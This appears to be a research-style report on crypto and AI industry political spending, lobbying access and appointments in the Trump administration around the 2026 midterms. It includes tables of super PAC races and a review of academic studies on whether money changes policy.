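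Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general elections. The losing candidates were Husted, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, and Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who led the House subcommittee on digital assets. Its one win was in Nebraska, where it spent nearly $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who had spoken well of crypto. The industry preferred Osborn's opponent, Pete Ricketts, because he was already an ally and sits on the Senate Banking Committee.

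Even White's stricter count doesn't measure how many votes the money changed. All three losers were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere, and Ricketts might have held Nebraska without help. White's count does show that a 92 percent success rate is no reason for politicians to think Fairshake can beat them.

### The AI networks' record

The AI networks also did well in races that their candidates were expected to win. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost in Illinois, and the other two had not yet had their primaries. Public First had backed the winner in 10 of its 11 races, losing only with Bores.

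The networks did much worse in close races. The table combines the close races that Sataua and White listed the morning after the election. Wins and losses are based on final results, even where a network spent its money in the primary.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th (primary) | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
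| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | – | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout | – | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
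| Nebraska Senate | – | $274,000 for Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Each network got the result it wanted in two of its five races. Leading the Future spent $8.4 million on the winning side of its races and $5.9 million, or 41 percent of the total, on the losing side. Public First spent 95 percent of its money on the losing side. Nearly all of that difference comes from New York. In the seven general elections, Leading the Future spent 96 percent of its money on the losing side, compared with 68 percent for Public First.

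These percentages are based on a small number of races, and a few others were still too close to call when the lists came out. Still, they suggest that neither network was good at winning close contests. In both races where the two networks opposed each other, Public First spent more and lost.

A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, did worse than either. It spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and Democrats won all four seats.

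White found that AI money as a whole favored Democrats, by $50.2 million to $28.8 million. Any money spent in a Democratic primary counts as helping a Democrat, including money spent attacking one. The $21.3 million spent for and against Bores in New York accounts for nearly all of the difference between the parties.

### The retreat in the autumn

Leading the Future had $31 million left for the midterms in July, after the primaries, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). AI groups did not spend heavily through November, although the article expected them to. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general elections and still had $34 million. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million, after spending about $10 million on general elections, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED reporting cited by Stan.

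Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The researchers and campaign observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". This explanation is plausible, but there are others. Primaries are cheaper to influence, as crypto's results show, and a group that wants allies in both parties gains little by helping to decide which one controls Congress.

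South Carolina was the main exception to this caution. American Mission and a second committee, Building the Future, which promotes data centers, spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, some of it in her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews' advertisements claimed that Graham cared more about promoting the president's data center than about the cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Andrews won 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent, in a state that had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998.

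The race shows how Fairshake's method can fail once voters have an opinion about the industry. A group can keep AI out of its advertisements, but it has to disclose its spending, and the opposing candidate can then make that spending an issue. This was harder with crypto in 2024 because few people expected the industry to build anything near their homes.

### What voters think

A Gallup survey found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans oppose building a data center in their area. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. The ballot results probably overstate national opposition, since people tend to organise such votes in places that already have an unpopular project.

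Newsweek went further and argued that politicians had lost their seats over the issue. It had rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. But its ratings also show that Republicans in Congress generally support data centers much more than Democrats do. In a year when Republicans lost badly, most defeated incumbents would have been boosters even if nobody had voted on AI. A better test would compare Republican boosters and skeptics in seats that were equally hard to hold.

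Anthropic cited a poll in February in which 69 percent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Yet Axios found in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Many people dislike AI but do not base their vote on it, so an attack like Andrews' works best when it connects AI to something they care about more, such as their electricity bills.

There is much less evidence about what voters think of the money itself. The campaigns in Illinois and South Carolina show that candidates think it is worth attacking. The November results don't settle whether voters were punishing heavy tech spending, although White suggested they did. Republicans without any tech money lost too, so the losses could reflect a backlash against the party rather than the donors.

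### How the groups explained the results

Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. This fairly describes Leading the Future's biggest races, but most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close contests lost, and Public First had suffered the most expensive defeat of all in New York. Sam Altman, whose company's president was among the largest donors, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

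Crypto lobbyists have been less pleased with the results than Fairshake's statistic suggests. Political Wire's excerpt describes them as scrambling to rebuild relations with Democrats and meeting "a wall of resentment", while people in the industry argue over whether the super PACs were too aggressive. Crypto groups spent about $170 million of the roughly $260 million available, leaving around $90 million for the next elections.

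## Access to officials

Crypto groups now need meetings with Democrats they spent millions of dollars trying to defeat. *Access* means contact with officials who can act on a request, while *influence* means a change in what those officials do. A company can have a lot of access but little influence, as when it meets with a senator who has already decided to vote for the bill it supports.

In the spring of 2026, the White House planned to have the government review frontier models for 90 days before their release. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump weakened the plan after the investor David Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long. Sacks and the industry leaders clearly had access to Trump, but we can't tell whether they influenced him without knowing what he would have signed if he hadn't heard from them.

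A company can also have frequent contact with officials because it is in trouble. Anthropic negotiated intensively with the administration in June 2026 because the Commerce Department had just put export controls on its models, but a simple count of meetings would make the company look well connected.

Outsiders cannot count the companies' meetings with officials, because Trump's White House does not publish its visitor logs, as Joe Biden's did, and lobbying reports don't list meetings. The SEC's crypto task force does publish its meetings with companies, so crypto firms' dealings with that agency are unusually well documented. Elsewhere, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs of access, such as appointments, seats on advisory councils, invitations, gifts and lobbyists' earlier careers.

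### Do donors get better meetings?

Donors often agree with the politicians they support, who might have met them anyway, so it is hard to tell whether donations lead to meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) uses a randomised experiment to avoid this problem. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked the offices of 191 House members to meet about a dozen of its local members, who wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. All the House members belonged to the same party, and none had yet sponsored the bill.

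The people who would attend had all donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and emailed one office in each group, chosen at random, about meeting "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email, except that it said "local constituents". The emails did not say who had received the donations.

| Most senior person at the meeting | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
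|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 3 (2.4%) | 5 (7.8%) | 7% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 3 (2.4%) | 8 (12.5%) | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 7 (5.5%) | 12 (18.8%) | 0.5% |
| Anyone at all | 55 (43.3%) | 31 (48.4%) | 26% |

There is good evidence that donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting but met much more senior people. Members of Congress were three times as likely to personally meet donors, but that figure is based on only eight meetings, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

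The experiment doesn't show why the offices favored donors. They may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew more about policy or cared more about the bill. It also couldn't measure influence. Only nine of the 191 members later sponsored the bill, in equal proportions from both groups, and some of those nine had never answered the emails.

Kalla and Broockman thought donations would probably increase access more for rich donors, who hand over checks in person. That is plausible for an investor whom nobody in Congress knows, but less so for Meta, since most congressional offices would meet its lobbyists even if it gave nothing. Donations may increase access more for companies that are new to Washington, as many AI and crypto firms were a few years ago.

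### What clients pay lobbyists for

Clients may hire lobbyists for their connections or for their knowledge of a subject. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) compared the two using federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2008, which named about 37,000 lobbyists. The paper counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues.

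When politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to start lobbying on the new committees' subjects. For example, when a member moved from a health committee to a defense one, a lobbyist connected to that member became more likely to work on defense. This suggests that clients paid for more than expertise, because the lobbyist knew no more about defense than before.

Outside lobbying firms charged 8 to 10 percent more when someone on the team had a relevant connection, and 3 to 5 percent more when someone was a relevant specialist. On an average report of $63,200, a connection added roughly $5,000 to $6,300 and expertise added $1,900 to $3,200. White House experience brought the largest premium, about 20 percent for a team whose members all had it. Lobbyists linked to a party also earned more when that party held power.

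Politicians seem more willing to listen to a lobbyist from the opposite party who knows the subject. Among the lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26 percent of the specialists came from the opposite party, compared with about 17 percent of the non-specialists.

The study measured what clients were willing to pay, and clients may have overestimated what connections would get them. Its measure of expertise is also crude, since a lobbyist who understands chips thoroughly might also work on taxes. The data end years before companies began lobbying on large AI models. Few officials understand these models, so expertise may be worth more now.

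### Appointments from the industries

Venture capital and crypto have supplied more officials to this administration than the social platforms or chip makers have. The best-known is David Sacks, whom Trump named White House adviser on AI and crypto in December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). As a part-time special government employee, Sacks could keep working at his firm, Craft Ventures, but was limited to 130 days of service. He spread those days over about 14 months, or roughly two a week, and left the post in March 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*).

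Although Sacks has left his post, he co-chairs the president's science council and can still reach Trump directly, Basu reported. He has also endorsed a midterm campaign of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda.

At least two officials came from Andreessen Horowitz. Sriram Krishnan, a partner, became a White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, a managing partner, became head of the federal personnel office. In October 2026 Trump put Kupor on a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Another member is Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is now the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, once chaired the SEC, according to Combs's *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026).

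Crypto companies have links to several of their regulators, including Paul Atkins of the SEC and Jonathan Gould, the comptroller of the currency, who was once chief legal officer of the Bitcoin company Bitfury. The industry has also helped to block an appointment. Trump nominated Brian Quintenz, Andreessen Horowitz's head of crypto policy, to lead the CFTC, but withdrew his name in September 2025 after the founders of the crypto exchange Gemini objected.

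Officials also move to industry. Bo Hines, who ran the White House crypto council under Sacks, stepped down in August 2025, according to DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*. Tether hired him within weeks and later made him head of its American business.

The large AI developers and platforms have had fewer people in senior government posts. But in June 2025, the Army made executives from Meta and OpenAI part-time reserve officers to advise on technology.

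### The science council

Trump named the first 13 members of his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in March 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, lists them all:

- **Chips:** Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD.
- **Social platforms and AI:** Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin of Google.
- **Computing:** Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and Michael Dell of Dell.
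- **Investment:** Marc Andreessen and David Friedberg.
- **Crypto:** Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of Coinbase.
- **Energy:** Jacob DeWitte of Oklo and Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems.
- **Universities:** John Martinis, a physicist.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Elon Musk's companies have no seat. A seat may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI's Sam Altman announced a huge data center project beside Trump at the White House on the second day of Trump's term.

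The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts what council members say in that role, because the council is a federal advisory committee. If Huang argues for chip exports at a council meeting, Nvidia doesn't have to count that as a lobbying contact.

### Invitations and gifts

Munis (2026) reports in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* that technology executives have become regular guests at the White House, attending dinners and a documentary screening. Zuckerberg, Altman, Su and the heads of Apple, Google and Microsoft attended a dinner there in September 2025. Crypto executives attended a White House summit in March 2025. In May 2025, the largest holders of Trump's crypto token won a dinner with him, which came close to openly selling access.

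Many of the same companies have given money to projects that Trump favors. His inaugural committee raised a record $239 million and had to name its donors. In October 2025, the White House published a list of donors to his new ballroom but did not say how much each had given.

| Company | Inauguration | Ballroom |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple | $4.9 million | Listed |
| Coinbase | $1 million | Listed |
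| Circle | $1 million | Not listed |
| Tether | – | Listed |
| Meta | $1 million | Listed |
| Google | $1 million | Listed; $22 million from a legal settlement |
| Amazon | $1 million | Listed |
| Microsoft | Said it would give $1 million | Listed |
| Apple | $1 million from Tim Cook personally | Listed |
| Nvidia | $1 million | Not listed, but Huang said he had contributed |
| OpenAI | $1 million from Altman personally | Not listed |
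| Anthropic | None reported | Not listed |

Ripple gave more to the inauguration than Coinbase reported spending on lobbying in all of 2023. Nvidia gave $1 million, more than its entire lobbying budget for 2024. Google's money for the ballroom came from YouTube's settlement of Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account. Meta settled a similar suit for $25 million, most of it for Trump's presidential library. Because settling also spares a company the cost of a trial, these payments are weaker evidence than a gift would be that the companies wanted to please him.

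Critics pointed out that several members of the science council had each given $1 million to the inauguration (Oramas, 2026, *Trump Taps Zuckerberg, Huang, and Coinbase Co-Founder for Revamped Science Council*). But Altman gave the same amount and got no seat, and Musk didn't get one either, though he had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump. Million-dollar gifts are so common among large technology companies that they may only keep a company from standing out the way Anthropic did.

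### Lobbyists from government

OpenSecrets, which tracks lobbyists' careers, has regularly found that most lobbyists for the largest technology companies once worked in government. The same is true of many other industries, so the share is probably weak evidence of which sector has the best access.

Official disclosures also make sectors hard to compare, because lobbyists have to list only the government jobs that count as covered posts. A former junior aide who answered a senator's mail must list that job, but a former career official who spent ten years writing export rules usually does not have to, although Nvidia might value that experience far more.

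Just before Trump's second inauguration, Meta made Joel Kaplan, a deputy chief of staff to George W. Bush, its head of global affairs. A year later it hired Dina Powell McCormick, who had worked in the White House during Trump's first term, as its president. Anthropic also tried to improve its connections by adding Chris Liddell, who had worked in the same White House, to its board in February 2026.

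### Nvidia and Anthropic

Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia did in the first half of 2026, but Nvidia had much better access to the president. Basu reported that in September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, paused a live interview at a technology summit to take a call from Trump, who told the audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax".

Even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not always get results from his access to Trump. In April 2025 he attended a fundraising dinner at Trump's Florida club, where seats reportedly cost $1 million. Days later, the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, and it did not relent until Huang met Trump again in July.

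Anthropic started from a worse position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported Kamala Harris and called Trump a "feudal warlord", according to Wikipedia's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*. The company also stopped using two law firms that had made deals with the administration. Wikipedia also says Sacks noticed that Amodei went to a conference in Davos instead of the inauguration. But Huang missed the inauguration too, to visit employees in Asia, so attendance can't explain much of the difference in their access.

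Despite the politics, Anthropic became the first AI company in the Pentagon's classified systems, with help from its investor Amazon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its relationship with the Pentagon broke down in February 2026 over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei said the military, not companies, makes military decisions, but that these uses need safeguards that "don't exist today", DW reported. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations, according to the Miami Herald.

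Fortune (2026) reported that officials considered two penalties that are hard to reconcile. They could declare Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label usually reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or use emergency powers to commandeer its technology. The label would treat Claude as a danger, while commandeering the technology would imply that it is indispensable. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought both sides had a point. He wrote that nobody would want the maker of a fighter jet to choose its missions, but that Congress should set the rules for military AI.

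Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense contractors then had to certify that they did not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in March, saying that hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk in the near term (Fortune, 2026). Musk and other competitors promised not to question Pentagon policy.

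A second clash came in June. Officials said Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, and the export controls that followed took its most powerful models offline, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The article attributed the clash largely to personalities and poor communication. Fortune blamed "a decision not to play by the new rules of Trump's Washington". Both accounts may be partly right, but better relations would not have settled a disagreement about autonomous weapons. OpenAI, which got on better with the administration, also had to delay its latest model because of the government that quarter, Axios found.

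The two companies' requests had quite different results:

| Company | What it asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sales of the H20 to China | Blocked in April 2025, allowed in July |
| Nvidia | Sales of stronger chips to China | H200 allowed with conditions; Blackwell refused |
| Nvidia | No new chip limits in the defense bill | Succeeded in 2025; close to losing in December 2026 |
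| Anthropic | Two limits on military use of Claude | Federal ban and supply-chain label |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Looser in January 2026; tighter on rented chips in November |
| Anthropic | No override of state AI laws without strong federal rules | Congress has passed no override |

Nvidia did best on decisions that Trump could make alone, while Anthropic did worst on those and better on decisions that depended on whether Congress acted. This pattern is consistent with access to the president helping mainly with his own decisions, though two companies are too few to prove it. Anthropic's lobbying may not have caused its better results, since many others wanted the same things.

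The dispute also helps explain why a company with poor access would spend more on lobbying. If $200 million of business was at risk, raising the chance of saving it by one percentage point would be worth $2 million, more than the $1.56 million Anthropic spent on all its federal lobbying that quarter. But its lobbying spending had already more than quadrupled in 2025, before the dispute with the Pentagon, so the dispute explains only part of the growth.

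Relations later improved somewhat. Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington in June to meet White House officials, the Miami Herald reported, and its models returned to the market. By late September Amodei was at the White House to sign the accord on AI safety.

### Expertise and conflicts of interest

Defenders of close contact usually argue that officials can't regulate a technology they don't understand. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders has helped widen America's lead. The argument about understanding has some merit, because an official who has to decide how long a safety review should last needs to know how long the tests take, and the people who know best mostly work for the developers.

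But those people also lose money every week a review delays a release. The science council's membership makes the problem worse, because most members run or invest in technology companies and only one is an academic. *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* reported that nine seats were empty, which left room for Trump to add more scientists.

The conflict-of-interest objection is strongest against Sacks, who helped write policy for industries in which he invested. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit. But he and his firm sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings after his appointment, according to Weiss (2025) in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. The sale largely answers the objection for those assets, but not for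 AI. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he and his firm still had stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to the technology. The White House had given him ethics waivers, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the rules. Sacks may well have favored light regulation even without any investments, but the public cannot verify that.

Officials can more safely get expertise from interested people if they also hear from those people's opponents. Bertrand and colleagues drew on a theory of lobbying in which a politician learns more from two biased experts who disagree than from one, because each knows the other may expose an exaggeration. For example, an official who spoke regularly to both Huang and Amodei in 2025 would have heard contradictory accounts of chip smuggling and had good reason to investigate. Trump, however, was on far better terms with Huang than with Amodei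 for much of 2025 and 2026.

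## Whether the money changes policy

Critics of corporate money usually argue that it changes policy as well as opening doors. Their argument has three premises:

1. Companies spend money in order to change policy.
2. Officials act differently because of the spending.
3. Policy ends up different from what it would have been without the money.

Companies' public requests usually show what they want, although companies also pay lobbyists to follow legislation and win contracts. To show that officials respond to money, a researcher has to compare officials or decisions that differ only in the money involved. Kalla and Broockman's experiment made this comparison for meetings, but not for votes. Even a changed vote may leave policy as it was. If a donor wins over three senators and the bill passes 70 to 30, it would have passed without them.

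### Why a correlation isn't enough

These comparisons are necessary because companies choose when to spend, so their wins and losses alone don't show whether the money helped. Suppose a chip maker has a 90 percent chance of stopping one bill without lobbying, so it spends only $100,000 on it. It has a 20 percent chance of stopping a more popular bill, so it spends $5 million and raises that chance to 40 percent. Across many bills like these, the company would lose more often when it spent more, even though the heavier spending doubled its chances.

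Donations can make donors look more influential than they are, because donors often give to politicians who already agree with them. The Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill* reported that French Hill, the Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, received $180,500 from crypto donors, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, received $116,500. Torres co-sponsored the CLARITY Act and co-founded the Congressional Crypto Caucus, so he would probably have voted for the bill without the money.

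Bronars and Lott (1997) pointed out that earlier studies of donations and votes fitted this explanation just as well as vote-buying. They then looked at retiring members of Congress, who no longer needed donations. Those members kept voting much as they had before, which suggests that donors had mostly backed people who shared their views.

### Richer sides win about half the time

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) published the broadest study of lobbying in Washington, *Lobbying and Policy Change*. To avoid picking only famous cases, they sampled lobbyists from disclosure reports and asked each one about the last issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

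Policy did not change on 58 of the issues, changed modestly on 13 and changed significantly on 27. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47 percent of the time, both close to chance.

One reason is that a well-funded campaign attracts well-funded opponents. Another is that rich and poor groups often work together. In a failed campaign against a tax on phone service, for example, phone companies paid for everything while consumer and Mexican-American groups represented the campaign in public. Meta's funding of a children's coalition is a similar arrangement.

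Money did matter somewhat once Baumgartner and colleagues compared each side's resources with its opponents' and took account of who in government was involved. Their estimates of a side's chance of success after two years were:

| Side | Situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy | Fewer resources than most | 76% |
| Defending existing policy | More resources than most | 94% |
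| Seeking change | Fewer resources than most | 17% |
| Seeking change | More resources than most | 32% |
| Defending existing policy | White House not pushing for change | 88% |
| Defending existing policy | White House pushing for change | 29% |

The president's position thus mattered much more than money. The effect of money also faded, and after four years it was weak for defenders of existing policy and gone for those seeking change.

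Existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so these results don't show that money has had little influence overall. The platforms, for example, have Section 230 and only need to defend it. AI developers face few federal rules, which helps any developer that wants none. On state AI laws, however, the companies are the ones seeking change.

The study also predates super PACs, which began in 2010. Because the researchers interviewed in-house lobbyists, they probably missed many small regulatory matters that engineers and lawyers handle. Chip export licences could easily be matters of that kind.

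### Small effects on valuable decisions

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied every energy policy proposed in Congress in 2007 and 2008, except those in spending bills. She tracked 538 policies as they moved between bills, because a provision that dies in one bill may pass in another. Congress enacted 45 of the 538. Energy companies and associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years, yet on average their lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points.

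Kang estimated that the lobbying was still very profitable, with average returns of 137 to 152 percent, because the policies were worth so much. If a policy is worth $800 million to an industry, and $300,000 of lobbying raises the industry's chance of getting its way by 0.09 percentage points, the lobbying brings in $720,000 on average, a profit of 140 percent. Nvidia's potential earnings in China could likewise justify spending $5 million on lobbying in 2025, even if the company expected to change very little.

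If lobbying pays so well, it is puzzling that companies don't do much more of it. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) raised the same puzzle about campaign donations. Kang's model suggests that companies don't lobby more because the first dollars have the most effect. Spending $66,000 against a policy lowered its chances by at most 0.4 points, and spending $3 million, about 45 times as much, lowered them by at most 1.2 points.

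Spending $3 million in favor of a policy raised its chances of passing by at most 0.05 percentage points, so blocking a policy looks far easier than passing one. But the estimate for blocking is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and Kang notes that the difference may disappear if the model assumes a different relationship between spending and success. Lobbying reports also don't show how much a company spent on each policy. Kang inferred these amounts by assuming that companies spend until an extra dollar returns only a dollar, but companies may not calculate that well.

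The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode found a bigger effect when they studied one very large bill, the Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009, which never became law. They used prediction-market prices to estimate how much each company would gain or lose from the bill, and found that companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying overall cut the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points. Kang's average is much lower partly because most of the 538 proposals she studied had little chance of passing anyway.

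Studies like these capture only part of what companies spend. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) also discusses charitable giving, public advocacy, anonymous political money and mobilising employees. If those channels work, weak results for reported lobbying understate companies' influence.

### Studies of crypto and AI

The most direct evidence on the recent disputes is about crypto. Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Break Everything*, compared how 212 House Democrats voted on the GENIUS and CLARITY Acts in July 2025 with the crypto money each had received since the 2022 election cycle. Every additional $1,000 was associated with 0.2 percent higher odds of voting for the GENIUS Act. For a member otherwise equally likely to vote either way, an additional $100,000 would correspond to an increase in the probability of voting for the act from 50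 to about 55 percent. Four-fifths of the Democrats had received less than $100,000.

The link was about half as strong for the CLARITY Act and narrowly missed statistical significance. Democrats were also more likely to support both bills if they were more conservative or if their districts were richer or had more Hispanic residents. Ferguson and colleagues suspect that the last result reflects the industry's promise of cheaper money transfers abroad.

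The study controls for ideology, but it can't rule out that donors gave more to Democrats they already expected to support crypto. It also counts donations through the end of July, about two weeks after the House voted, so a few may have been rewards for their votes.

The same team had better evidence in an earlier study of banking, which tracked whether Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank financial reforms later voted to weaken them. Each additional $100,000 from the financial industry was associated with 13.9 percent higher odds of switching. Because these Democrats had changed their votes, it is less likely that donors were simply backing old allies, though donors may have guessed who would switch.

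Research on AI companies relies more on interviews and descriptions of tactics. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and advocacy groups in early 2024. Most didn't think regulatory capture had happened in American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence companies had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, which David Sacks later accused Anthropic of doing.

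In fifteen of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts mentioned agenda-setting, such as persuading officials that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. Experts in only four interviews called donations an important channel at the time. The interviews took place before AI companies and investors had built their own super PACs, so the experts would probably give money more weight today.

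Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) map what they call industry interference and government complicity in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. The tactics they found include lobbying, political donations, jobs for former policymakers and retaliation against whistleblowers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. A list of tactics is good evidence that companies try to shape policy, but it can't show what the law would have been without their efforts.

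### Passing, blocking, rewording and deterring

Money can help a company pass a law, block one, change its wording or deter someone from proposing it. Some of these are harder than others, so a company may be better at some than at others. The table groups the main outcomes since 2025 by type and includes a judgment of how well companies' spending explains each.

| Effect | Outcome | Other explanations | How well spending explains it |
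|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | GENIUS Act became law | Trump's support, divided banks | Partly |
| Passing | CLARITY Act failed in the Senate | Trump's crypto profits, community banks | Badly |
| Passing | Congress did not override state AI laws | Opposition from both parties and the states | Badly |
| Blocking | Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act | White House support for Nvidia | Fairly well |
| Blocking | Chip limits entered the 2026 defense bill | Smuggling investigation, distrust of China | Badly |
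| Blocking | House left out app-store age checks | Rich companies on both sides | Partly |
| Wording | SB 53 lost its audits and larger fines | Fear of another veto | Fairly well |
| Wording | Governor Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act | Wish to match California | Partly |
| Deterring | Legislators may have held back AI or crypto bills | Lack of interest or votes | Unknown |

The GAIN AI Act is one of the best pieces of evidence that money changes policy, because Nvidia spent heavily to stop a single provision that few voters had heard of. But the White House's support may have mattered more than the spending, and similar lobbying was close to failing by December 2026.

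A legislative committee wrote that amendments to SB 53 were meant to address opponents' concerns, which links the lobbying to the result. This is clearer evidence of the influence of lobbying than of money, because a trade association can send a letter for almost nothing, and legislators may have found some of its arguments convincing.

The CLARITY Act's defeat is the outcome that spending explains least well. According to Davis-Diver, the crypto industry had spent $206 million on the midterms by the time of the vote. The money may still have helped the bill get further than it otherwise would have. The same could be true of federal preemption, which Republican leaders kept reviving after it failed.

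The effect of money on the GENIUS Act is harder to judge. Even if crypto money cost Sherrod Brown his Senate seat in 2024, that seat didn't decide the bill, which had eight more votes than it needed to overcome a filibuster. The industry's money decided the outcome only if it changed the votes of at least nine senators. They would most likely be among the 18 Democrats who voted yes, some of whom may have had Brown's defeat in mind.

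### Rival explanations

Party control explains a lot of what crypto companies gained. The SEC, for example, dropped its case against Coinbase before Congress had passed anything. The Senate Banking Committee also split almost entirely along party lines over the CLARITY Act, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026).

But money may also affect which party is in control. *After Citizens United* (2020) compares states before and after federal courts struck down their limits on outside election spending. Republican candidates won more often once the limits were gone. An earlier study of state bans on corporate and union spending, *The (Non-)Effects of Campaign Finance Spending Bans on Macro Political Outcomes* (La Raja and Schaffner, 2012), found little effect on which party governed or how often incumbents won. If the later result is right, some of the apparent effect of party is an indirect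 effect of money.

Public opinion matters most on issues that voters notice. Many people have views on chatbots that talk to children about suicide, and senators approved new rules for these chatbots with little dissent. Companies probably get more for their money on subjects that few voters care about, such as how the law classifies a crypto token or the wording of an audit clause.

Divisions within an industry can also cancel out its spending, as when crypto companies disagreed over the CLARITY Act in January 2026. Crypto donors split too. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who own the exchange Gemini, gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024 but then moved more than $21 million to a rival committee that openly supports Trump, White reported. AI companies are at least as divided, since Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite chip policies.

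Opposing lobbies from other industries have a similar effect, as the community banks showed in September. Kang estimated that when both supporters and opponents lobbied on an energy policy, about 20 percent of their combined effect cancelled out, so opposition alone can't explain the small effects of lobbying in her data.

### Can a super PAC deter legislators?

Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, built a mathematical model of how a threat to spend money, like Fairshake's, can work even if nobody spends it. Suppose two candidates in a close race don't care much about crypto. A super PAC tells them that if only one of them supports its bill, it will spend $10 million to help that one. Each candidate is then safer supporting the bill, whatever the other does. Once both support it, the super PAC has no reason to spend, and the public records show no money.

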